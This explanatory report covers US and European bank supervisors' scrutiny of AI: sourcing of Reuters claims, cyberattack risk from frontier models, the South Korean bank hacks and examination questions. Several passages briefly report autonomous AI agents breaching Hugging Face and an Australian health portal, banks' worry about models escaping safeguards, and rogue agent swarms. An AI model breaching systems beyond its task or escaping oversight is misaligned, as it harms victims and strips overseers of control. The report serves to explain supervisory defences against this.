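# How US and European banking regulators are scrutinising banks' use of AI

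## What was reported in October 2026, and how banks are supervised

Banking regulators are public authorities that license banks, write rules for them and check that they operate safely. During 2026, regulators in the United States and Europe asked banks how they use artificial intelligence (AI) and whether they could withstand attackers who use it.

Much of what the public knows about the American side of this effort comes from one Reuters article, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The article, published on 13 October 2026, reported that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Its main claims all come from unnamed sources, and the number of sources varies by claim.

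| What Reuters reported | Who told Reuters |
| --- | --- |
| Regulators are working harder to keep the dangers of AI in banking under control | Six people familiar with the matter |
| Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models | Two of those people |
| The questions cover Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence, and control over increasingly autonomous systems | Three of those people |
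| Supervisors including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) are pressing banks to improve recovery plans, because they fear serious disruption sooner than before | Three people with knowledge of the supervisors' thinking |
| AI could do major damage to banks and financial markets within six months | One senior executive at a large European bank |

Anand and colleagues also wrote that banks may need to invest heavily in recovering from cyberattacks, and that some countries may issue more formal guidance. They attributed these claims to "sources" without saying how many. They also mentioned public events, including a hack on South Korean banks and a call by JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, for corporate leaders to join an industry group on AI risks. These events help explain why a regulator might worry, but they are not evidence of what regulators are doing.

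### What the unnamed sources can establish

The Reuters journalists know who these people are but did not name them. "Familiar with the matter" could describe a bank examiner, a compliance officer or a lawyer who advises a bank, and two people might have learned the same thing in the same meeting. More people described the questions than confirmed which agencies were asking them, possibly because a banker knows what the bank's own examiner asked but may not know what other agencies are doing.

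Sourcing like this is decent evidence on simple facts, such as whether examiners are asking banks about AI agents. Anyone who was in the room knows, and plenty of bankers would notice if the story were false. It is much weaker evidence on scale. Two people confirming that three agencies are asking questions doesn't show how hard the agencies are pressing or whether the answers alarmed anyone. It is weaker still on forecasts. The executive's six months would end in about April 2027, and the remark shows that someone near the top of one large bank is frightened, but not how likely the damage is.

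Other outlets soon carried the story, but the two articles cited here draw on the same Reuters interviews and add no independent support. International Business Times' *Could Rogue AI Threaten The Global Banking System?* (2026) names the three American agencies as the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and adds that the inquiries extend to large, midsize and smaller lenders. Skai.gr's *Οι τραπεζικές εποπτικές αρχές εντείνουν τους ελέγχους στην AI* (2026), a Greek retelling, cites two sources for the content of the questions, whereas Reuters had three.

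It is unclear whether the authorities commented. *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), an unsigned digest on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, seems to follow the Reuters report to its end and includes no official response. But the digest is short and could easily have omitted a refusal to comment from the Federal Reserve, if there was one.

The report is easier to check for Europe, where officials have voiced similar concerns in public. In July the ECB told banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). On 30 September its president, Christine Lagarde, said in a speech in Frankfurt that the growth of AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). The same day, Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI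 kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted a "kill switch", which usually means a control that lets a firm stop an AI system quickly. A week after the Reuters report, the Bank of England was considering a stress test, an exercise that works out how firms would fare in an imagined crisis, to examine AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). All this makes the reported pressure on European banks easy to believe. The more striking claim, that supervisors now expect serious disruption sooner than they used to, still depends on the three people who described the supervisors' thinking.

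The American claims have less public support. In June The Daily Record (2026) reported, again from unnamed sources, that supervisors were gathering information about banks' practices rather than restricting particular uses of AI. On 23 November Reuters followed up with an exclusive, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Banking and industry sources told Reuters that US banks were tightening controls on their own AI agents to prevent this. That is consistent with the October account, but the banks may equally have been responding to the news rather than to examiners. So the questioning is very probably real, but it is much less certain how widespread or forceful it is.

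### Supervision and rule-making

The people who spoke to Reuters were describing supervision, the continuing oversight of individual banks. Rule-making is a different activity, even where the same agency does both. To make a rule, an American agency normally publishes a draft, invites public comment, and then issues a final text that binds every bank within its scope. This often takes a year or more, and a court can then strike the rule down.

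Supervisors work bank by bank. They read internal documents, question managers, test controls and tell the board what to fix. US agencies do this through examinations, which federal law generally requires every 12 to 18 months, and they keep standing teams assigned to the largest banks.

Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans. A rule might require every lender to give rejected applicants a reason, while an examiner would ask this particular bank who tested the system, who monitors it now, and what happened the last time it went wrong. The examiner can ask these questions without a rule specific to AI, because American law already allows the agencies to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and running a badly controlled computer system can count as one.

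Besides writing rules and examining banks, agencies issue guidance, which tells banks what they expect but is not binding. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that recent federal guidance had stopped short of rules on banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The guidance has a large gap because the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from it, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

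If the October report is right, American examiners have been asking about AI agents, which their agencies' own guidance leaves out. Asking lets an agency learn how banks use these agents before it commits itself to a text. The Daily Record described a formal request for information in much the same way, as a step that imposes no rules but helps agencies gather input before they decide whether to act. But when the official who rates a bank asks a question, the bank may treat it as an instruction, and outsiders get no chance to object as they would to a draft rule.

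Most bank supervision is confidential, so the public usually doesn't hear of it. American regulations treat examination reports, ratings and related correspondence as the agencies' property and generally forbid banks to disclose them without permission. Laws in the EU and the UK also bind supervisors to secrecy. The oldest reason for this secrecy is to prevent bank runs. Depositors who learn that examiners doubt a bank may withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail over a problem its managers could have fixed. Managers also speak more freely when their answers stay private, and a list of a bank's unrepaired cyber weaknesses would show an attacker where to start.

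Confidentiality rules explain a good deal about the Reuters report. A banker who tells a journalist what an examiner asked may be breaking those rules, and so has good reason to stay anonymous. An agency will ordinarily refuse to discuss an examination whether the account of it is right or wrong, so readers would have learned almost nothing from a "no comment" from the Federal Reserve. American agencies do publish most of their formal enforcement orders, but they usually issue an order only after private requests have failed.

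### Who supervises whom

In the US, who supervises a bank depends on its charter, the licence under which it operates. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's own agency and a federal one. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC if it has not. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC insures deposits at nearly all banks and deals with those that fail.

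State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to review banks' AI. The four largest US banks, however, have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. Since every state-chartered bank with insured deposits also has a federal supervisor, a joint inquiry by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC could in principle reach practically any US bank.

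In the euro area, a bank's size determines who supervises it. The ECB directly supervises the large banks, called significant institutions, through teams of its own staff and officials from the member states. There were about 110 of these banks in July 2026. National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight. The ECB mostly applies laws that others wrote. For example, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, sets binding rules on technology risk for financial firms.

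DORA does not apply in the UK, which has left the EU. The Bank of England supervises banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority, which writes many of the rules it enforces. A separate body, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees how customers are treated and how firms behave in markets. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors the financial system as a whole. Popowicz reported that its members warned in September 2026 that technology is increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined.

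A single large bank can answer to nearly all of these authorities. The Federal Reserve supervises JPMorgan Chase's holding company, the OCC supervises its main American bank, and the FDIC insures that bank's deposits. The ECB supervises the group's bank in Frankfurt, and the Bank of England supervises part of its business in London. The ECB's July demand covers the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and Pape presented it as a preview of what American regulators may eventually ask for. International banks tend to share technology across borders, so a change the ECB requires in Frankfurt may well reach New York before any American agency asks for it.

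### AI agents, frontier models and software flaws

Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, according to The Brussels Times. Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy. In a typical case, an employee would ask a chatbot to summarise a contract and then read the answer.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. Lagarde said agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. A bank might tell an agent to cut its holdings of a falling currency at the lowest cost. The agent would read the latest prices, choose what to sell, place the orders, check how the market responded and adjust the next orders, without anyone approving each trade. If the agent made a mistake, the bank might already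 have sold the currency before anyone could step in, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone acts on it.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In mid-2026, bank supervisors were focused on Mythos, a frontier model from the American AI company Anthropic. The Daily Record reported that cybersecurity experts believe Mythos poses significant challenges to banks, because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in their ageing computer systems. A bank could also use Mythos to find flaws in its own payment software before a criminal does.

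Engineers build an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a trading system, and giving it permission to use them. A bank can run an agent on a frontier model or a less capable one, and it can also use a frontier model without tools, for example to draft letters. The harm an agent can do inside a bank therefore depends on its permissions as well as on how capable the model is.

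Supervisors' worries about cyberattacks involve vulnerabilities, exploits and patches. A vulnerability is a security flaw in software. For example, a bank's website might check a customer's password at login but never check whether the account number in a later request belongs to that customer. A flaw like this can go unnoticed for years. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, such as a short program that logs in as one customer and downloads the statements of thousands of others. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check.

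Banks usually test a software patch before installing it, because a faulty one could stop payments. An attacker who has a working exploit can use it until the bank installs the patch. Much of the concern about frontier models is that they could find flaws and write exploits quickly, leaving banks less time to install patches.

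## How AI changes the risk of cyberattacks on banks

An attack that starts from a software flaw has four stages. Someone discovers the flaw, turns it into an exploit, uses the exploit to get into the bank's systems, and then does damage, such as copying customer data or locking files for ransom. AI can speed up every stage, though some much more than others.

AI helps attackers most with finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Both used to depend on a small number of specialists, who might spend weeks reading code to find one serious mistake. A capable model reads code far faster, and an attacker can run a hundred copies at once. Writing an exploit is largely trial and error, which suits an AI agent because it can make an attempt, read the error message and try again. Even a patch can help attackers, because comparing the software before and after the update shows roughly where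 the flaw was, and they can then target banks that haven't installed it yet.

Breaking into a particular bank is harder to speed up, because the attacker usually has no copy of the bank's network to practise on and clumsy attempts set off alarms. Here AI mainly helps by letting one person run agents against many banks at the same time. Once inside, an attacker can do damage within minutes. In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Stealing money tends to take longer, even for a faster attacker, because a large payment may need a second person's approval.

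In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned of a "collapse of defensive time buffers". These buffers are the days or weeks that defenders used to have before anyone could exploit a new flaw. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

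### Old systems and fixed patching schedules

Many large banks still keep accounts on decades-old software. Some of the engineers who wrote it have retired, the documentation has gaps, and the original supplier may no longer issue patches. Newer systems, such as the mobile app, depend on the old ones in ways that nobody has fully mapped, so a small change can stop payments somewhere unexpected. Banks therefore test each change for a long time, or leave a flaw in place and put other barriers around it. Old software used to have some protection because few criminals could read its code, but that protection weakens once an AI model can read it for them.

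Banks also tend to install patches in batches, often once a month, so that engineers can test many changes together and install them on a quiet weekend. Installing updates too quickly can be risky. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks. A monthly cycle was a sensible compromise when most exploits took weeks to write. According to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, by May 2026 the ECB no longer thought this cycle adequate and wanted banks to assume that attackers had AI tools as capable as any the banks could get.

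### A hypothetical patching example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the patching schedule matters. Suppose a bank installs patches every T days and flaws appear evenly over the cycle. A working exploit exists E days after each flaw appears, where E is at most T, and a patch for each flaw is ready by the bank's next patching day.

If a bank patches every T days, a flaw stays open until the next patching day, up to T days later. An exploit that takes E days to arrive comes before the patch only if the flaw appeared in the first T − E days of the cycle. The share of flaws still open when the exploit arrives is therefore (T − E)/T.

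These flaws then stay open to attack for between zero and T − E days, or (T − E)/2 days on average. Multiplying that average by their share of all flaws gives a mean exposure of (T − E)²/(2T) days across all flaws, including those the bank patches in time.

| Days between patches (T) | Days until an exploit exists (E) | Flaws still open when the exploit arrives | Mean exposure per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
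| 30 | 20 | 33% | 1.7 days |
| 30 | 1 | 97% | 14 days |
| 7 | 1 | 86% | 2.6 days |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 1.6 days |

If the bank keeps patching monthly while E falls from 20 days to 1, the share of flaws still open when the exploit arrives roughly triples and the mean exposure rises more than eightfold. Weekly patching removes most of the extra exposure, and patching every five days brings exposure back to about where it started. But the share of flaws still open stays high at either pace, and the bank would have to patch every day and a half to bring it back to a third. The faster patching that supervisors now demand therefore gives attackers much less time but still leaves them many flaws to exploit, so the bank also has to detect intruders quickly and be able to restore its systems.

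The example simplifies reality by treating all flaws as equally dangerous and counting a flaw as exposed even if nobody attacks. It also assumes that suppliers deliver patches promptly, but Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported in December that authorities faced calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies. If only the attacker knows about a flaw, there is no patch to install, so the bank's schedule makes no difference.

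### What Claude Mythos showed

Anthropic released its AI model Mythos in April 2026 and at first restricted who could use it. Test results that month showed that advanced hacking abilities had arrived sooner than AI and cybersecurity specialists expected, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). By August, the model had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by Anthropic's own count, as Campagne (2026) noted in *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* for the consultancy Capco. The figure does not measure successful break-ins.

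Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems. Some of those weaknesses may have been minor, but these banks have some of the largest security budgets of any private companies and had presumably been looking for such weaknesses for years. A supervisor could reasonably conclude that smaller banks had at least as many.

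Euro area supervisors had a further reason for alarm because their banks couldn't run the same search. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said in May that euro area banks had no access to Mythos, but that this was "not an excuse for inaction." Restricting a model keeps it away from criminals, but also from most of the firms they attack. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how soon a similar model becomes available elsewhere.

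Chinese models took about four months to match Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests, but only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones, according to an ECB study reported by EconoTimes. Supervisors had been concerned about other models from the start. Germany's BaFin named both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it warned banks about capable new models, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*.

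A good score on a test of this kind shows that a model has the skills for part of an attack, but is weaker evidence of how often a whole attack on a well-run bank would succeed. In a typical test, the model has to break into a small system built for the test, often with nobody defending it. A real bank has staff who watch for intruders and can cut off a suspicious connection.

Central bankers had begun to treat this as a question of financial stability. The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), published in the spring, said AI and other new technologies could bring a "qualitative leap" in attack tools, which would require at least a partial rethink of existing security strategies. In *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* (2026), Olli Rehn, governor of the Bank of Finland, described the ESRB's warning as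 part of a new phase in thinking about financial stability, which had traditionally concentrated on matters such as banks' capital and levels of debt. In November, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate worry for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). These statements show how widely officials share the concern, but they rest on much the same evidence about what AI models can do.

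### The ECB's study of AI and cyberattacks

On 16 November the ECB published a more systematic attempt to assess the threat, as a special feature in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, by Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues (2026), uses records of cyberattacks from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a public database, and the reports banks must file under DORA about major technology incidents. It also compares AI models' scores on cybersecurity tests with what the models cost to use.

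Their main argument is that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them, and work in regulated firms that make decisions more slowly. They conclude that this could leave defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term.

Attackers can manage with cheap models while defenders need expensive ones because attackers can tolerate a higher rate of failure. Suppose a cheap agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A criminal who makes ten thousand attempts for a small sum can expect about ten successes, but a bank that uses the same agent to look for flaws will miss nearly all of them. This is consistent with the study's price comparison, in which Chinese models generally cost much less than American ones, often come in versions that anyone can download and modify, and suit large volumes of simpler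 work.

The attack records are weaker evidence. They show a rise in recent years, but the database broadened its inclusion rules in February 2023, which may explain some of it. The database covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, and it omits many financially motivated ransomware attacks, which are among the most relevant to banks. Reporting delays also make the latest months unreliable. The paper acknowledges these limitations. Even a complete count of attacks would not show how many attackers had used AI, or whether they would have failed without it.

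The DORA reports are more reassuring. Between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, malicious actions caused a relatively small share of major incidents at euro area banks, and most incidents had limited effects, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). No cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system. In June, the EU's financial supervisory authorities had also found relatively few cybersecurity incidents among the major technology failures that firms reported. The law firm A&O Shearman took this to suggest that existing systems were working well.

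That is a fair reading of the past, but the figures cover less than six months after Mythos's release, and for part of that time few people could use a comparable model. The figures would look much the same whether banks' defences were strong or attackers had only just begun to use the new tools.

In its latest annual review of banks, the ECB found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The poor scores are more worrying than the 92%, because an inspector who looks hard at a large bank's technology will nearly always find something to fix. Together with the incident reports, the scores suggest that many euro area banks have so far avoided serious harm despite defences that the ECB considers weak.

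### The hack of South Korean banks

In late September 2026, South Korean banks began to disclose that someone had stolen customer data. Shinhan Bank said the thief had obtained personal information on about 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119. By 9 October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports of them, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. Two weeks later, the country's financial regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, according to Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026).

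The banks and regulators established that the thefts happened and how many people they affected. The evidence that AI was involved comes from CrowdStrike, which traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of sessions with AI tools. According to its report of 7 October, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI agent for testing network security, together with large language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

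Session records are unusually good evidence because they show what the attacker asked the AI for. Investigators often have to infer the use of AI from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks like this one, so it has a commercial reason to stress how alarming they are. But inventing the evidence would be risky, because South Korean police are investigating the same case.

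The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the person was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It also pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, partly because the attacker had asked Claude to write a CV with personal details. Those details could be false, and a man who answered a phone number from the report told Reuters that he knew nothing about it. CrowdStrike could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

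Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When asked what AI had enabled this person to do, he answered, "All of it." The tools found the weaknesses and did work that used to need a specialist, which let one person attack many institutions in a short time. But Meyers blamed poor basic security for the attacker's success. The weaknesses were of a kind that security testers have known about for decades. In several cases the attacker got in through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used, and Meyers said that banks which tested only their central systems had left the others exposed.

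The case therefore supports part of what supervisors fear, because it shows that AI can enable a person of modest skill to steal data from several banks within weeks. It doesn't show that AI can breach a well-defended bank, and the reports describe stolen data rather than stopped payments or missing money. The more practical lesson for supervisors may be that the danger doesn't depend on the strongest models. An attacker looking for neglected websites has little need for the hardest skills that cybersecurity tests measure, so restricting access to frontier models would do little to prevent a similar attack.

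### The Hugging Face breach

A person chose the targets in the South Korean attack, but an incident at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, raised the possibility of attacks in which no person does. In their October report, Anand and colleagues wrote that rogue AI agents developed by OpenAI had been involved in a breach of the platform. They mentioned the incident in one sentence, citing earlier Reuters reporting, and did not say how large a part the agents played or what harm followed.

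In a second case, Australia said in September that an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June, according to Claims Journal. Neither victim was a bank, so these incidents can't show how well a bank's defences would have held up. But they matter for how banks think about attackers. Criminals usually weigh the likely reward against the chance of prison, and banks and police can influence both. An agent that breaks into a system while pursuing another task doesn't make that calculation, and it may belong to a respectable company that never intended an attack.

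By late September, banks were preparing for groups of AI agents that act together outside human control, Crosman (2026) reports in *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms*.

### Why most flaws never lead to an attack

The patching example counts every open flaw, but only a small share of the flaws on record are ever used in a real attack. Many of the others are in obscure products, give an attacker little of value, or work only under unusual conditions. A bank can therefore cut much of its risk by quickly patching the few flaws that criminals are already using and leaving the rest for its normal patching cycle. The US government keeps a public list of flaws known to be in use.

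The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is a strong argument against panic over the raw number AI finds, but weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If AI helps people find twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit the same share, the number of exploited flaws doubles. Any recent figure for the share may also be too low, since victims often discover an attack months after it happened. And the share has been low partly because few people had the skill to write exploits, so criminals saved that skill for the most rewarding flaws. AI makes exploits easier to write, so the share may not stay low.

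Many attackers don't need a software flaw, because they can trick an employee into giving them a password. AI can also help them do this, for instance by imitating a colleague's voice. CrowdStrike found that intrusions which began with a deceptive phone call doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In a separate report in May, CrowdStrike (2026) found that intrusions in which a human attacker worked inside a financial firm's systems had risen 43% worldwide over two years, as attackers abused trusted accounts and online software services. A bank that patched every flaw within an hour would still be open to this kind of attack, so supervisors who concentrate on patching speed could miss a good part of the problem.

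### AI in defence, and Dimon's industry group

Defenders can use the same models, as the US banks did when they used Mythos to look for weaknesses. South Korean banks have promised to invest more in AI-based security since the hacks, according to Moon. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. A bank can give a model its source code and a full map of its network, which an outsider has to piece together, and it can search for flaws before the software goes live. Once the bank fixes a flaw, no future attacker can use it. Over several years, defenders might use AI to remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones, which would make banks safer.

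A model may find a hundred flaws in a day, but a bank still has to check that each one is real, repair it without breaking anything else, and get approval to install the change. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws more than the effort of fixing them, and attackers only have to find them. This is probably the best reason to expect a dangerous few years, even if defenders win in the end. How long this period lasts depends on how far banks can automate testing and repair, and on how many of them can use the best models. The largest technology suppliers may be well placed to help. According to the ECB publication, some of them are likely to have privileged access to frontier models and the expertise to protect their clients with them.

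Banks also have a reason to work together because they use much of the same software, so a flaw that one bank finds is likely to exist at others. Dimon wants corporate leaders to join a group with a US focus, but its value is hard to judge because Anand and colleagues did not describe its members or plans. American banks have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since 1999 through an organisation called FS-ISAC. A new group would be most useful if it added something that FS-ISAC lacks, such as early access to new AI models or direct contact with the companies that build them.

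The ECB study called for larger-scale cooperation among banks, AI developers, software suppliers, cybersecurity firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and authorities in different countries. A US-focused group could bring together some of these, but it would do less for the euro area banks that had to prepare for Mythos without being able to use it, unless its members shared their findings outside the US.

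## What US regulators ask banks about AI

US examiners ask about AI when they review a bank's loans, capital and computer systems, rather than in a separate inspection. A council of US regulators writes common examination procedures, but it had not issued an AI handbook when Cain wrote *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* for an accounting firm in 2026. Examiners therefore adapt the questions they already ask about software, lending and suppliers.

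### How an examination works

Examiners usually write to the bank to request documents some weeks before they start their review. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent in sanctions screening, the check that stops banks from dealing with sanctioned people and companies. Ordinary software compares each payment with the official lists and raises an alert when a name looks similar. Most alerts are false, because many people share a name with somebody on a list. The agent dismisses the alerts it classifies as false and passes the rest to staff.

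In the letter, the examiners might ask for a description of the agent, the name of the manager responsible for it, any test results, and a record of its decisions. They would then interview the manager and the engineers, partly to check whether their accounts match the documents. Federal law gives examiners access to a bank's records, so the bank can't simply refuse to answer, and knowingly misleading an examiner is a crime. A manager who doesn't know the answer can say so, but the examiners may then conclude that nobody is in charge of the agent.

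Examiners can also recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts by hand. If the agent wrongly dismisses one alert in 50, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one mistake. If it wrongly dismisses one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 5%, and examiners would need to recheck about 3,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Yet a single missed match can be a serious breach of sanctions law. Sampling works badly for such rare mistakes, so examiners have good reason to ask how the bank tested the agent and who monitors it.

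If the answers are poor, examiners normally first discuss the problem with managers. They can list a more serious weakness in the examination report as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix, and they later check the fix. Poor controls can also lower the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. A bank with a low rating may pay more for deposit insurance and have trouble getting permission to buy another bank. If the problem persists, the agency can issue a formal order, fine the bank or remove managers.

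In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed narrowing the grounds for these steps by tightening the definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices, as part of a plan to focus supervision on material financial risks. According to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*, Democratic senators objected that examiners would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks and wait until harm was evident. Many AI risks are of this kind. A bank whose sanctions agent has never made a costly mistake could argue that missing test records are a paperwork problem, and the narrower definition would make it harder for the examiner to disagree.

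Banks also complain that the documents they hand over may not be safe. The OCC disclosed in 2025 that intruders had read its emails. Sanneh reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (2026) that in July 2026 the agencies said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, for instance by reading it at the bank. They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised the banks' data. Pape pointed out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026) that this promise is in an unenforceable memo, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

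### The questions Reuters reported in June

The fullest public account of the regulators' questions is *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters story published in The Daily Record. Three unnamed sources described what the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks, in writing and in conversation, during routine examinations. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond.

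The table below lists the reported subjects alongside examples of what a bank might produce. The examples are illustrative and did not come from Reuters.

| What examiners asked about | What a bank might produce |
| --- | --- |
| Where the bank uses AI in lending, checks on customers' identity, and sanctions screening | A list of these systems, with the purpose of each and the manager responsible |
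| Whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits | Its access settings, and the results of attempts to extract forbidden data |
| Human oversight, kill switches, and who has authority to intervene | The names of the people who can stop the system, and the record of a drill |
| Whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards | Contracts and the vendor's security reports |
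| Contingency plans if the AI fails | A procedure for doing the work without it |
| How the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach (one source only) | A replacement vendor and an estimate of how long the switch would take |

In the areas that examiners wanted banks to map, a mistake can break the law. A lender that turns down an applicant generally has to give the reasons, and a bank can face a penalty for a forbidden payment even if nobody there knew about it. These duties are the same whether a clerk or an AI system makes the decision. According to The Daily Record's sources, the agencies rely on consumer protection law and on their existing guidance about models and outside suppliers.

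Drawing up such a map is difficult because, as Cain notes, AI often reaches banks inside products they already use, such as fraud monitoring tools, with little visible change for the user. A bank that lists only the AI it chose to buy will miss some of the AI it uses.

The question about inferring data is probably the least familiar to banks. Traditional controls decide which files a program can open. An AI system with no access to medical records might still infer from payments to a clinic and a wig shop that a customer has cancer, and disclose it to an employee who should not know. Checking the system's file permissions would not reveal this, so the bank has to test what the system writes as well as what it can open.

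### What the October report added

Of the questions that Anand and colleagues reported in October, those about Chinese-developed technology and AI agents in cyber defence appear to be new. An agent that defends a network is useful because it can act before a person has read the alarm. But an agent that can disconnect a suspicious computer could also mistakenly disconnect one that processes payments, which may do as much damage as a small attack. The question about Chinese technology is part of a wider concern about where banks get their AI and who could interfere with it.

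International Business Times wrote that regulators wanted to know whether banks could monitor and shut down autonomous systems that behave unexpectedly. This was only partly new, since the June sources had already described questions about human oversight and kill switches, and had said that a central concern was stopping AI systems from exceeding what they were meant to do. The kind of system examiners had in mind may have changed.

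The October story also described wider scrutiny than the June one, involving three agencies rather than two and explicitly including midsize and smaller lenders. The addition of the FDIC fits with this, because many of the banks it primarily supervises at the federal level are small. But one of the June sources had said that AI came up in every bank examination, which would already have included small banks, so the apparent expansion may partly reflect better reporting. The October story is also only partly independent confirmation of the June one, because Nupur Anand worked on both and some of the same people may have spoken to Reuters each time.

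The same question can be much harder for a small bank to answer. A large bank has engineers who can inspect and test an AI system, while a small one often rents nearly all its software and may depend on the vendor to explain it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that regulators should not hold every firm to requirements built for large, complex uses of AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026). Asking small banks about AI is compatible with that view if examiners accept simpler answers.

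### The guidance on models, from 2011 to 2026

Regulators' questions are based partly on model risk management, the practice of testing, documenting and monitoring the models a bank relies on so that their errors do not cause losses. A typical model is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. If it predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank has 200 more bad loans than it planned for.

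The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the subject in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Its central idea, which survives today, was "effective challenge", which means that a bank should have each important model criticised by experts who understand it, did not build it, and have enough standing to get it changed. They examine the model's theory and data, usually before the bank first uses it, and later compare its predictions with what happened.

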